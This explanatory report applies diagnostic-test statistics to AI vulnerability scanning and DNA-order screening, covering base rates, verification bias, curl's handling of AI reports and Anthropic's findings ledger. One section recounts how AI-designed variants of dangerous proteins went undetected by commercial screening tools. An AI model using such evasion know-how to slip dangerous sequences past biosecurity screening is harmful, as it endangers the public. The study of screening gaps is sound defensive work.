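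Overall accuracy hides the problem. The invented detector classifies 95% of the files correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right. Ding and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure of vulnerability detection for this reason. They also reject the F1 score, because it doesn't reflect how far sound code outnumbers vulnerable code. Instead, they propose tuning each detector until its false alarm rate is below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and then measuring how many vulnerabilities it misses. Even this limit allows many false alarms in a large codebase. If a detector with a 0.5% false alarm rate caught every vulnerability in the 35,000 files, only about one in six of the files it flagged would be vulnerable.

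### Intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* examined it in systems that search a network's activity logs for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring prevalence when judging what a test result means.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that together produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. The table shows how often an alarm would be real.

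| Intrusions detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Losing 30% of the detections makes little difference, but a hundredfold increase in the false alarm rate makes the alarms almost worthless.

Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Nobody had studied this for intrusion detection, but research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, even the 58% in the table is barely acceptable.

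### A test set with realistic rarity

Few evaluations measure performance at a realistic prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, RARE25, a competition for AI systems that look for early cancer in images of the esophagus. The patients have Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining that slightly raises their risk of cancer. Doctors examine them regularly, and almost all the images are normal.

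The organisers kept a hidden test set of 23,176 normal images and 3,232 images with early cancer or precancerous changes. Abnormal images made up 12% of this set, far more than a doctor would see, so the organisers also drew 1,000 samples that each had 100 normal images for every abnormal one. They ranked the eleven teams by positive predictive value at the setting where each system caught 90% of the abnormal images.

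The winning system had a positive predictive value of 32% on the full test set but only 3.5% at the realistic ratio. The 32% figure implies that the system flagged about 27% of the normal images, so its likelihood ratio was 0.90/0.27, or about 3.4. Multiplying this by prior odds of 1 to 100 gives about 3.3%, close to the measured 3.5%. The formula works well here because the organisers changed only the ratio and drew the abnormal images from the same collection each time.

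### Why correcting for prevalence is not enough

As in the family doctor example, putting a realistic prevalence into the formula removes only part of the error, because the sensitivity and specificity still come from the original study. Bentley and colleagues used the same values for every country, which they conceded was "somewhat artificial".

One RARE25 team measured an average AUROC of 0.95 for its system on held-out parts of the training data, but the system's AUROC fell to 0.77 on a separate set of images. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a random abnormal image a higher score than a random normal one. Rarity can't explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common abnormal images are. The separate images came from more hospitals, and the first estimate rested on few abnormal cases, so a different spectrum and overfitting may both have contributed. The mix of cancers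 also mattered, because Jaspers and colleagues found that every team consistently detected the advanced ones, while most systems struggled with the subtlest.

In the 35,000-file example, the 5% false alarm rate matters most. If it rose to 13%, as LineVul's did on whole codebases, the positive predictive value would fall from 1.8% to 0.7%. If the benchmark's sound files were all patched versions of its flawed files, the false alarm rate on ordinary code might be lower, and at 0.5% the positive predictive value would be 15%. A recalculated figure of 1.8% could therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction, even if the evaluator knew the prevalence exactly. In practice, evaluators don't know the prevalence, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a codebase contains.

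### Reports without a check

A small experiment in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) suggests what unchecked reports look like. Yohn, Flancher and colleagues asked three open models to find security problems in three Python programs and compared the results with those of Bandit, a conventional tool that searches code for known risky patterns. The models read each file once and could not run any code.

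The models found at most a quarter of the issues that Bandit rated as medium or high severity. Yohn and colleagues then examined the models' reports that matched nothing in Bandit's output, and the table shows what share they judged clearly mistaken.

| Program | Bandit's medium and high issues | gemma3 | llama3.1 | qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2ban | 37 | 80% | 40% | 14% |
| Beaverhabits | 4 | 88% | 46% | 28% |
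| Yum | 0 | 89% | 59% | 40% |

For all three models, the share of mistaken reports was higher in programs where Bandit found fewer serious issues. The formula predicts this, although three programs are too few to establish a pattern. Some mistakes were crude, such as treating the name of a weekday in a standard library as a leaked password. The models also often gave file names or line numbers that did not exist.

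These were small, older models running on a laptop, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. Bandit is also an imperfect reference standard, and a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that Bandit missed. But the experiment shows how much work unchecked reports can create for others, since Yohn and colleagues had to compare them with the code by hand.

### Automatic checks

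The main reply to the base-rate argument is that people don't have to read the false reports. An intrusion alarm concerns an event that is already over, but software can still test a suspected flaw. The AI system can write an input that should trigger the flaw, and an automatic check can run the program on that input. If the program doesn't crash, the system discards the report.

The check acts as a second test with its own sensitivity and false alarm rate. Suppose it confirms 60% of the 32 real flaws in the example and wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 of the false reports. About 19 real flaws and 2 false reports will remain, so the positive predictive value rises from 1.8% to about 90%. But the check also rejects 13 real flaws, which lowers the sensitivity of the whole process from 90% to 54%.

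Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what it costs to confirm a flaw:

cost per confirmed finding = (cost of the scan + reports × cost of one check + surviving reports × cost of one human review) / confirmed findings

Without a check, all the reports go to a person, and the review cost per confirmed finding is the cost of one review divided by the positive predictive value. This can be far more than the cost of the scan. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), the founder of the file-transfer program curl, quotes the security vendor Contrast Security on a scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. The quotation doesn't give the number of real flaws, so we can't calculate the review cost per confirmed finding.

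We can borrow those prices for the invented scan and assume that a check costs $2.

| | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | $315 | $315 |
| Automatic checks | $0 | $3,560 |
| Human review | about $64,000 | about $750 |
| Confirmed flaws | 32 | 19 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | about $2,000 | about $240 |

The check cuts the cost of each confirmed flaw to about an eighth. If the check were assumed to cost $10, each flaw would cost about $1,000, still half the cost without a check. The base-rate argument is therefore much weaker against a system that can test its own reports than against one that only labels code.

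However, a check can confirm only the kinds of flaw it was built to recognise. A crash is good evidence of many memory errors, but nothing crashes when a website shows one customer another customer's invoices. To check for that automatically, somebody must first specify what each customer may see. Weak encryption also runs without visible fault. Some flaws appear only when two operations happen at almost the same moment, or on hardware that the test environment lacks. A failed check doesn't prove a report false, because the model may have identified a real flaw but failed to write an input that triggers it.

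### Reproducible bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. According to Daniel Stenberg's blog, more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in problems that language models had made up. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Invented reports are no longer the main problem. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* in October that they had been "practically gone" since the spring, and reports now often come with a working demonstration. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another post by Stenberg, says the share of reports that are confirmed is back at 15 to 16%.

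In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's AI service for scanning important open-source projects. Each came with a reproducer, an input or small program that triggers the reported behaviour. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
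| Completely wrong | 1 |

The positive predictive value is 41/45 (91%) if the target is any bug, but 5/45 (11%) if the target is a vulnerability. Both figures describe the same reports, so a claim that most of a system's findings are "real" means little until we know the reference standard. The change recommended in the completely wrong finding would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix.

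The 11% partly reflects a stricter standard, because curl's maintainers had recently begun to reject unlikely problems that they might once have accepted as minor vulnerabilities. They did this because AI models find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Other problems cause a failure every time, so a developer would notice them at once. A reproducer can demonstrate both kinds of problem. Three of the four findings that the maintainers rejected after the Mythos scan concerned behaviour already described in curl's documentation (daniel.haxx.se).

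### Attackers can stop early

Suppose an attacker and a maintainer each go through the 1,780 unchecked reports from the invented scan in random order. The attacker can stop at the first real flaw, which on average is the 54th report. The maintainer has to read all 1,780 to be sure of fixing all 32 real flaws. At $36 per report, the attacker spends about $1,900 and the maintainer about $64,000. If both use the automatic check, the first report that passes it will probably be real.

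This exaggerates the attacker's advantage, since many real flaws are useless for an attack. Most of the vulnerabilities found in curl are minor, but one serious flaw can be enough. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week* of 16 October that curl had just published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release. One was a memory error that could let an attacker run code remotely, though only after "a long series of bad luck". An attacker can also choose a less carefully maintained program. A low positive predictive value is therefore weak evidence that a model would be of little use to attackers.

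More accurate reports have not reduced maintainers' work. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, wrote that assessing a report can take from hours to several days and usually involves several people. The curl project was then receiving three or four reports a week, and by mid-2026 it was receiving more than one a day. Stenberg says that better reports take longer to assess, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Curl also cannot simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to list a genuine one, someone can appeal and another organisation may list it instead.

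The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July. In the blog archive *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from it but warned that reports might have piled up in the meantime. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that volunteers can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws before a fix is released.

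The finder can also do some of the sorting. In September, AISLE sent curl 160 problems that it had already classified as ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* of 25 September that the maintainers were fixing them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline. They could do this because nobody had claimed the bugs were vulnerabilities.

The curl maintainers still had a heavy workload in December. OSS-Scanner sent them another 25 findings in the first week, all of low severity. They postponed these until after the next release, for which they already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December (Stenberg, 2026).

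## What is lost when only some results are checked

The curl maintainers judged all 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported in November. Larger programmes can't check everything, so they review some of what a model flags and little or none of the code it passes over. Medical researchers call this partial verification, because only some people receive the reference standard. Statisticians can correct the verification bias it causes, but the corrected estimate depends heavily on how many missed cases the checks find, and that number is often close to zero.

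### Filling in the missing biopsies

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine a programme that scans 500 people for cancer. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy, the reference standard, to anyone with an abnormal scan. A few people with normal scans also have a biopsy.

| | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer | No cancer |
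|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Among the 115 people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the calculation leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed.

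Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction, which estimates what the other biopsies would have shown:

1. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer. Applied to all 100 people with abnormal scans, this gives about 67 with cancer and 33 without.
2. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer. Applied to all 400 people with normal scans, this gives 50 with cancer and 350 without.
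3. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%.

The unadjusted figures suggested a scan that catches nearly every cancer but raises many false alarms. The corrected figures describe almost the opposite. As a formula:

corrected sensitivity = (F × f) / (F × f + U × u)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged units, and f and u are the shares of the checked units in each group that proved positive.

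The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. If doctors biopsied the 40 people with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360. The correction would then overestimate the number of missed cancers and make the scan look worse than it is.

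Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, advise satisfying the assumption by checking a random share of the people who test negative. This did not happen in their own data, which came from a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion. Any estimate of the cancers missed in the other 220 therefore rests on one man who was not chosen at random.

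### How much one missed case matters

Cronin and Vickers recalculated their example with fewer cancers among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan.

| Missed cancers found in 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the sensitivity by 10 percentage points, although only one result in a study of 500 people has changed. Each missed cancer counts ten times because the 40 people represent 400. Chance could easily produce such changes, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 in 40 runs from 4% to 27%.

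They also simulated studies of 5,000 people using a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. When 10% of participants were verified, the corrected AUROC was close to the true value on average, at 0.76. But the middle 95% of results ran from 0.58 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 when everyone was verified. This made a study of 5,000 people about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. Verifying 60% of participants didn't help when almost all of them had high test results, because the studies still found almost none of the cases the test had missed.

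Published studies have the same weakness. In one study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, only 122 of 435 women had the reference examination, and it found no disease in those with a negative swab. The researchers reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. A heart scan study with 32 missed cases gave a much more stable sensitivity estimate of 65%. With 25 or 40 missed cases, the estimate would have changed by only 3 points.

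### An audit of unflagged code

In an invented example, a model scans 10,000 files and flags 200. Reviewers check 40 of the flagged files and find 30 faulty, so we'd expect about 150 of the 200 to be faulty. They also audit 100 of the 9,800 unflagged files.

| Faulty files in the audit of 100 | Estimated faulty files among all 9,800 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 98 | 60% |
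| 2 | 196 | 43% |

If the audit finds one faulty file, the unadjusted sensitivity is 30/31, or 97%. The corrected figure is 60%, but it is very imprecise. The 95% interval for one faulty file in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 98%. An audit of 1,000 files that found 10 faulty ones would take much more reading and still leave a range of 46% to 76%.

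Running a second tool on the unflagged files should help an evaluator find more missed flaws for the same amount of reading. Day and colleagues extend the correction to several tests by applying it separately to each combination of results. The evaluator could likewise audit many of the files that only the second tool flagged and a few that neither tool flagged, then scale the number of flaws found in each group up to the group's full size. The evaluator still has to choose the files at random within each group.

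In software, the audit itself is also unreliable. A person reading a file with no idea what might be wrong with it probably misses flaws much more often than a biopsy misses cancer. If the auditors catch only half of the faulty files they read, the one they found should count as two, and the sensitivity is 43% instead of 60%.

### When flagged and unflagged code get different checks

Reviewers of flagged files have an easier job than auditors of unflagged ones, because the model's report shows where to look and may include an input that triggers the flaw. This is differential verification, in which some units are checked against a different reference standard from others. According to Pavlou and colleagues, using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

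Suppose experts check all 200 flagged files and confirm 150. For the other 9,800, the evaluator consults the public list of vulnerabilities, which contains 10 of the 98 flaws that the model missed. The other 88 faulty files count as sound, and the model is scored as correct for not flagging them. Its sensitivity appears to be 150/160, or 94%. This error is harder to notice than partial verification because every file has a verdict. It occurs whenever a benchmark treats code as sound because nobody has reported a flaw in it.

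Reviewers can also distort the results by starting with the findings that look best, as AISLE did when it examined the top 30 to 40 from its kernel scan. In the invented example, 75% of the 40 reviewed findings were real. If those were the ones the model was most confident about, and only 40% of the other 160 are real, the model found 94 faulty files instead of 150. Its positive predictive value is then 47%, not 75%, and its corrected sensitivity falls from 60% to 49%. The estimate of positive predictive value is unbiased only if reviewers check every flagged unit or a random sample of them.

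### Anthropic's reviewed findings

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Carlini and colleagues supported their claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities with a review of 198 reports. Outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, they would include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

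However, they also said that they sent the highest-severity findings to the human reviewers, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. By May the results looked less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, reports that reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. Only 69% of the real findings therefore kept such a rating, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier 89% exact agreement unless the two samples or the reviewers differed.

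Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real and serious. This calculation is the first step of the Begg and Greenes correction and relies on the same assumption. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software security company, objected that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample and may have been the best candidates.

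Maintainers, who know how people use their software, have been stricter than the reviewers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security describes one case in which Mythos Preview rated a flaw in the program Temporal as critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

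### The public ledger

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source findings, along with a ledger that has an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
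| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without the independent review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the others are real, to 99%, if all of them are. It is unlikely to be at either extreme, but we can't infer from the 94.2% where in that range it lies, because the firms gave priority to findings of high and critical severity.

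The 94.2% also counts duplicates and findings that the maintainer won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). This is reasonable for judging how often the model is right, since a duplicate is a correct flag, but it is misleading as a guide to how many different flaws the model found.

Duplicates seem to be common among the findings that nobody reviewed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the number sent straight to maintainers at nearly 5,000. By November the total had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic explained that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting some it had withdrawn.

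None of these totals measures sensitivity, because the ledger contains only code that a model flagged. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, on which models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities to over 85% in less than two years. But CyberGym describes each flaw to the model, so its scores don't measure sensitivity either.

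### What an unfixed finding means

The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted only 217 entries marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). According to Poireault's account of the review, another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers and 193 had not yet. The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Poireault describes the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, but Anthropic had reported many of them without an independent check.

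The fix rate depends greatly on what we count. VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the candidates, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic's total of 629 patches is 12% of the reported findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference between the two totals to the ledger, where only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed". The trend also depends on which total we use. VulnCheck has found 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic's total has risen from the 421 that Garrity quoted then to 629. VulnCheck, like Anthropic, has an interest in the answer, because it sells vulnerability data.

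An unfixed finding may be false, or it may be real and waiting for a maintainer to fix it. Developers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The number of reported findings in the ledger rose from about 2,300 in early September to about 5,100 in early November, so many of the reports were probably recent. Several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Some real flaws never appear as successes because they were patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity found 18 such flaws.

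So the low fix rate is not evidence of a low true positive rate, but it does mean that most of the findings still lack the confirmation a fix would provide. For findings that nobody reviewed, the only evidence that they are real is the model's own work. Any real flaws that remain unfixed still expose users, so the fix rate also helps show whether the programme has made software safer. But a fix doesn't prove that a flaw was dangerous, since maintainers also fix ordinary bugs.

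VulnCheck relied on a partial check when it cited curl as a reason to doubt the 94.2%. At that point the maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as vulnerabilities, or 24%. Stenberg's final tally was 5 of 45, or 11%. The lower rate strengthened VulnCheck's point, but the early figure was more than twice the final one.

### Planting flaws to count the misses

An evaluator who inserts flaws into a program knows where each one is and can count how many a system misses without auditing the rest of the code. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities.

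Cybersecurity Dive reported that seven teams reached the final, where they searched 54 million lines of code containing 70 planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they found 54 of the 70 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The 77% combines all seven teams' results, so it doesn't show how sensitive any one system was. DARPA's results page gives higher figures of 86% and 68%. These match 54 and 43 out of 63, so DARPA may have removed seven flaws from the total after the event.

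The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. If they had found the same share of real flaws as of planted ones, about 77%, the code would have contained only about 23 real flaws, which is implausibly few for 54 million lines. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by November in curl alone, which has about 185,000 lines of C. Many of those were minor, and the 54 million lines may include some code more than once, but this can't explain such a large gap. The teams almost certainly missed a much larger share of the real flaws than of the planted ones.

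One likely reason is that a real flaw in a well-tested program has already survived years of review. Carlini and colleagues note that almost all the trivial bugs in such programs are gone. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices, and it used 65,535 to mean that a position belonged to no slice. An attacker could build a frame with so many slices that one of them had that number. The numbering dates from 2003 but became dangerous only when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Someone planting flaws for a competition would struggle to imitate that history.

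Planting flaws brings back an artificial spectrum, because the organisers choose what to insert and probably favour flaws that they can describe, trigger and score. An inserted flaw may also be easier to find because it stands out from the surrounding code, or from the public version that a model saw in training. It may instead be harder to find than an accidental flaw if the organisers hide it well. Planting solves the problem of unchecked negatives, but it measures sensitivity only to the planted flaws.

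The same caution applies to Aardvark, a security agent that OpenAI introduced in October 2025. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and artificially introduced vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories, and described this as evidence of "high recall and real-world effectiveness". The figure supports high recall on those repositories, but it combines two kinds of vulnerability that could differ greatly in difficulty, and neither is a sample of the vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

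Results from live code don't fill this gap. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* describes 30 days of testing in which Codex Security, Aardvark's successor, reported 792 critical vulnerabilities and over 10,000 of high severity. Nobody has a list of the vulnerabilities it missed. ThaiCERT also says the false positive rate fell by more than half compared with the prototype, but this could mean a fall from 60% to below 30% or from 2% to below 1%.

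### Waiting for the misses to appear

Some medical studies count misses another way, by following patients for years to see who develops the disease. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of studies that used MRI to detect early multiple sclerosis, with follow-up ranging from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity, presumably because some missed cases had not yet become apparent.

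An evaluator could save a model's findings and later count the flaws that other people discovered in the same version of the code. Curl's history allows a rough estimate of this kind. The Mythos scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability in May, and in October the project published 24 in a single release. If 12 of those 24 were already in the code that Mythos scanned, the code had at least 13 vulnerabilities, and the scan found one of them, or at most about 8%. This estimate covers only one scan of an unusually well-audited program.

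## Where the same problem appears in biological evaluations

Software that screens DNA orders has to separate dangerous sequences from harmless ones, much as a medical test separates sick people from healthy ones, so spectrum bias affects both in the same way. The lessons from medical testing apply less directly to other biological evaluations, in which evaluators ask a model questions or measure what people achieve with its help.

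| Evaluation | What it does | Does spectrum bias apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Separates dangerous sequences from harmless ones | Directly |
| Prediction of a protein's function or a virus's virulence | Separates proteins or viruses that have a property from those that lack it | Directly |
| Question sets with known answers | Marks a model's answers right or wrong | By analogy |
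| Randomised trials of people doing laboratory work | Compares the success rates of two groups | Hardly at all |

### Test sets for DNA screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to compare customers' orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. When the software flags an order, staff look into the customer before filling it. The software looks for "sequences of concern". The US government's 2023 guidelines define these as stretches of at least 200 DNA letters that best match an organism or toxin on either of two official lists, unless an unlisted organism has the same sequence.

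In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) describe a test set built by NIST, the US standards agency. The positives were 200-letter fragments of genes that came from listed organisms and that public databases link to disease. None of these fragments was found in an unlisted organism. The negatives were random fragments from bacteria and from viruses that infect bacteria, excluding listed organisms and known pathogens. The final set had 499 positives and 500 negatives.

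This is a two-gate design with clear positives and clear negatives. NIST chose clear cases so that DNA companies could demonstrate a baseline level of screening.

All six tools that Laird and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of at least 95% and an accuracy of at least 97%. Forty-three positives were each missed by at least one tool, and 33 negatives were each wrongly flagged by at least one. If we count each tool's verdicts separately, the average sensitivity was about 98.5% and the false alarm rate about 1.1%.

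Many of the false alarms involved near relatives of dangerous organisms. Of the 33 wrongly flagged negatives, 17 came from a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has close relatives that cause disease. NIST had not looked for such relatives when it picked the negatives. Researchers routinely use this strain, so its genes are probably common in real orders.

Real orders also contain far fewer positives than the NIST set, where half the sequences are positive. The share varies by company and depends on how the company interprets the rules. To study the effect of interpretation, Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) collected 141,651 publicly available synthetic sequences and sorted them by risk in *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening*. This is closer to a single-gate design, because the sequences entered the study before anyone had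 classified them.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordered sequences is a sequence of concern (an invented figure). With the average error rates above, the predictive value formula gives about 8% correct flags, compared with 99% on the NIST set. Most of the correct flags would presumably be for orders from legitimate researchers, so an order from someone planning harm would be rarer still. Laird and colleagues warn that false alarms tire reviewers, who may then miss a real threat.

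### When the tools supply the labels

Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, assembled a much larger collection of about 1.1 million sequences that includes the missing hard negatives. They grouped listed organisms with their unlisted relatives, and added engineered parts that researchers often reuse and genes from common laboratory organisms, because both often cause false alarms.

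The share of the near relatives' sequences flagged by at least one of four tools was 1.73%, compared with 6.6% of NIST's negatives flagged by at least one of six. The comparison is rough because the tools and sequences differed, and many of the newer sequences were much longer than 200 letters, which may have made them easier to classify. Still, these tools seem to handle near relatives far better than the small language models handled the patched FreeBSD function.

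The labels in this collection have a different weakness, because the initial ones came from the tools themselves. Alexanian and colleagues labelled a sequence as one to flag if at least one tool flagged it and none cleared it, and as harmless if at least two tools cleared it and none flagged it. If all four tools wrongly cleared a dangerous sequence, the collection would list it as harmless, and each tool's error would count as a correct result. Basing the labels on the tools' own results breaks the independence condition that Ransohoff and Feinstein set for medical tests.

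Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that the tools' judgements have no inherent authority. They describe how a consortium of DNA companies, tool developers and scientists now settles disputed cases using written criteria based on published research. This has reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for listed viruses and by 10.7% overall.

Counting everything from a listed organism as dangerous would be simpler but would probably mislabel most of it. Even in the bacterium that causes anthrax, most genes have little or nothing to do with the disease. The tools reached a clear consensus on only 52.8% of the sequences from listed organisms and toxins, largely because many of the genes are poorly understood. Labelling them all as positives would repeat the mistake of the software datasets that labelled every function changed by a fix as vulnerable. *ADAPT*, a paper about a programme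 for detecting AI-enabled biological threats, attributes both false alarms and missed threats to the lack of a clear definition.

### Variants that do not exist in nature

The positives in both collections come from known organisms and toxins. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested screening tools on harder cases. They used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to the German news site heise online.

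*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Microsoft's summary of the study, reports that thousands of variants went undetected. The researchers then worked with the developers of the screening tools on an update. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

We can't tell from these figures how much the update helped, because the "thousands" were counted across all the variants, while the 97% applies only to the ones considered most dangerous. We would need the detection rate for that same group before the update.

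The 97% also depends on an unusual reference standard. Nobody made the proteins, so the danger of each variant is a computer's prediction. If some of the missed variants would not have worked, missing them was not a real error. The tools may also have missed more than 3% of the real threats if some variants rated less dangerous would have worked. The developers updated the tools after seeing what kind of variant they missed, so the result may not carry over to other kinds. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said that companies screen for known proteins of concern and that predicting new ones is a significant challenge for the future.

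Even so, the study shows how much the choice of positives matters. Tools can do very well on fragments of known pathogens and still miss many designed variants. A regulator can therefore infer little from a tool's sensitivity on the NIST set about how well it would detect designed proteins.

### Predicting what a protein or virus will do

Some biological models take a sequence and predict what a protein does or how harmful a virus would be. Developers often test such a model by comparing its predictions with existing laboratory measurements. The measured proteins are not a random sample, because somebody chose to study each one and managed to get a result.

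The labels used to test virulence predictors can be misleading. Laird and colleagues describe a bacterial gene that a public database lists as a virulence factor, meaning it helps the bacterium cause disease. Experiments had shown that the gene helps the bacterium survive the body's defences, but many harmless bacteria use versions of it for ordinary metabolism. A predictor that learned to flag this gene would score well against the database but raise false alarms on harmless bacteria. Genes whose function is unknown have no reliable label, so they tend to be missing from such tests.

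A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of proteins that closely resemble well-studied ones and 55% of others. If 95% of the proteins in a retrospective test set closely resemble well-studied ones, the model will score 88%. If only 20% of the new proteins a laboratory wants to assess do, the model will be correct for 62% of them.

In a prospective test, the model makes its predictions and a laboratory then checks them. In a recent example, Claude Mythos Preview designed proteins to attach to a particular target, and 40% of them worked in the laboratory, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Human entrants in an earlier competition had a success rate of 3.7%.

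The 40% is a positive predictive value, the share of the model's chosen designs that worked. It is stronger evidence than a score on old measurements because nobody could have looked up the results in advance. But it covers a single target, and it doesn't measure how many workable designs the model failed to propose. The competition's entrants may also have been more willing to submit long shots, which would make the comparison with them unfair. An evaluator would have to test the same model on the same task against both old and new measurements to find out how far retrospective scores overstate performance.

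### Questions with known answers

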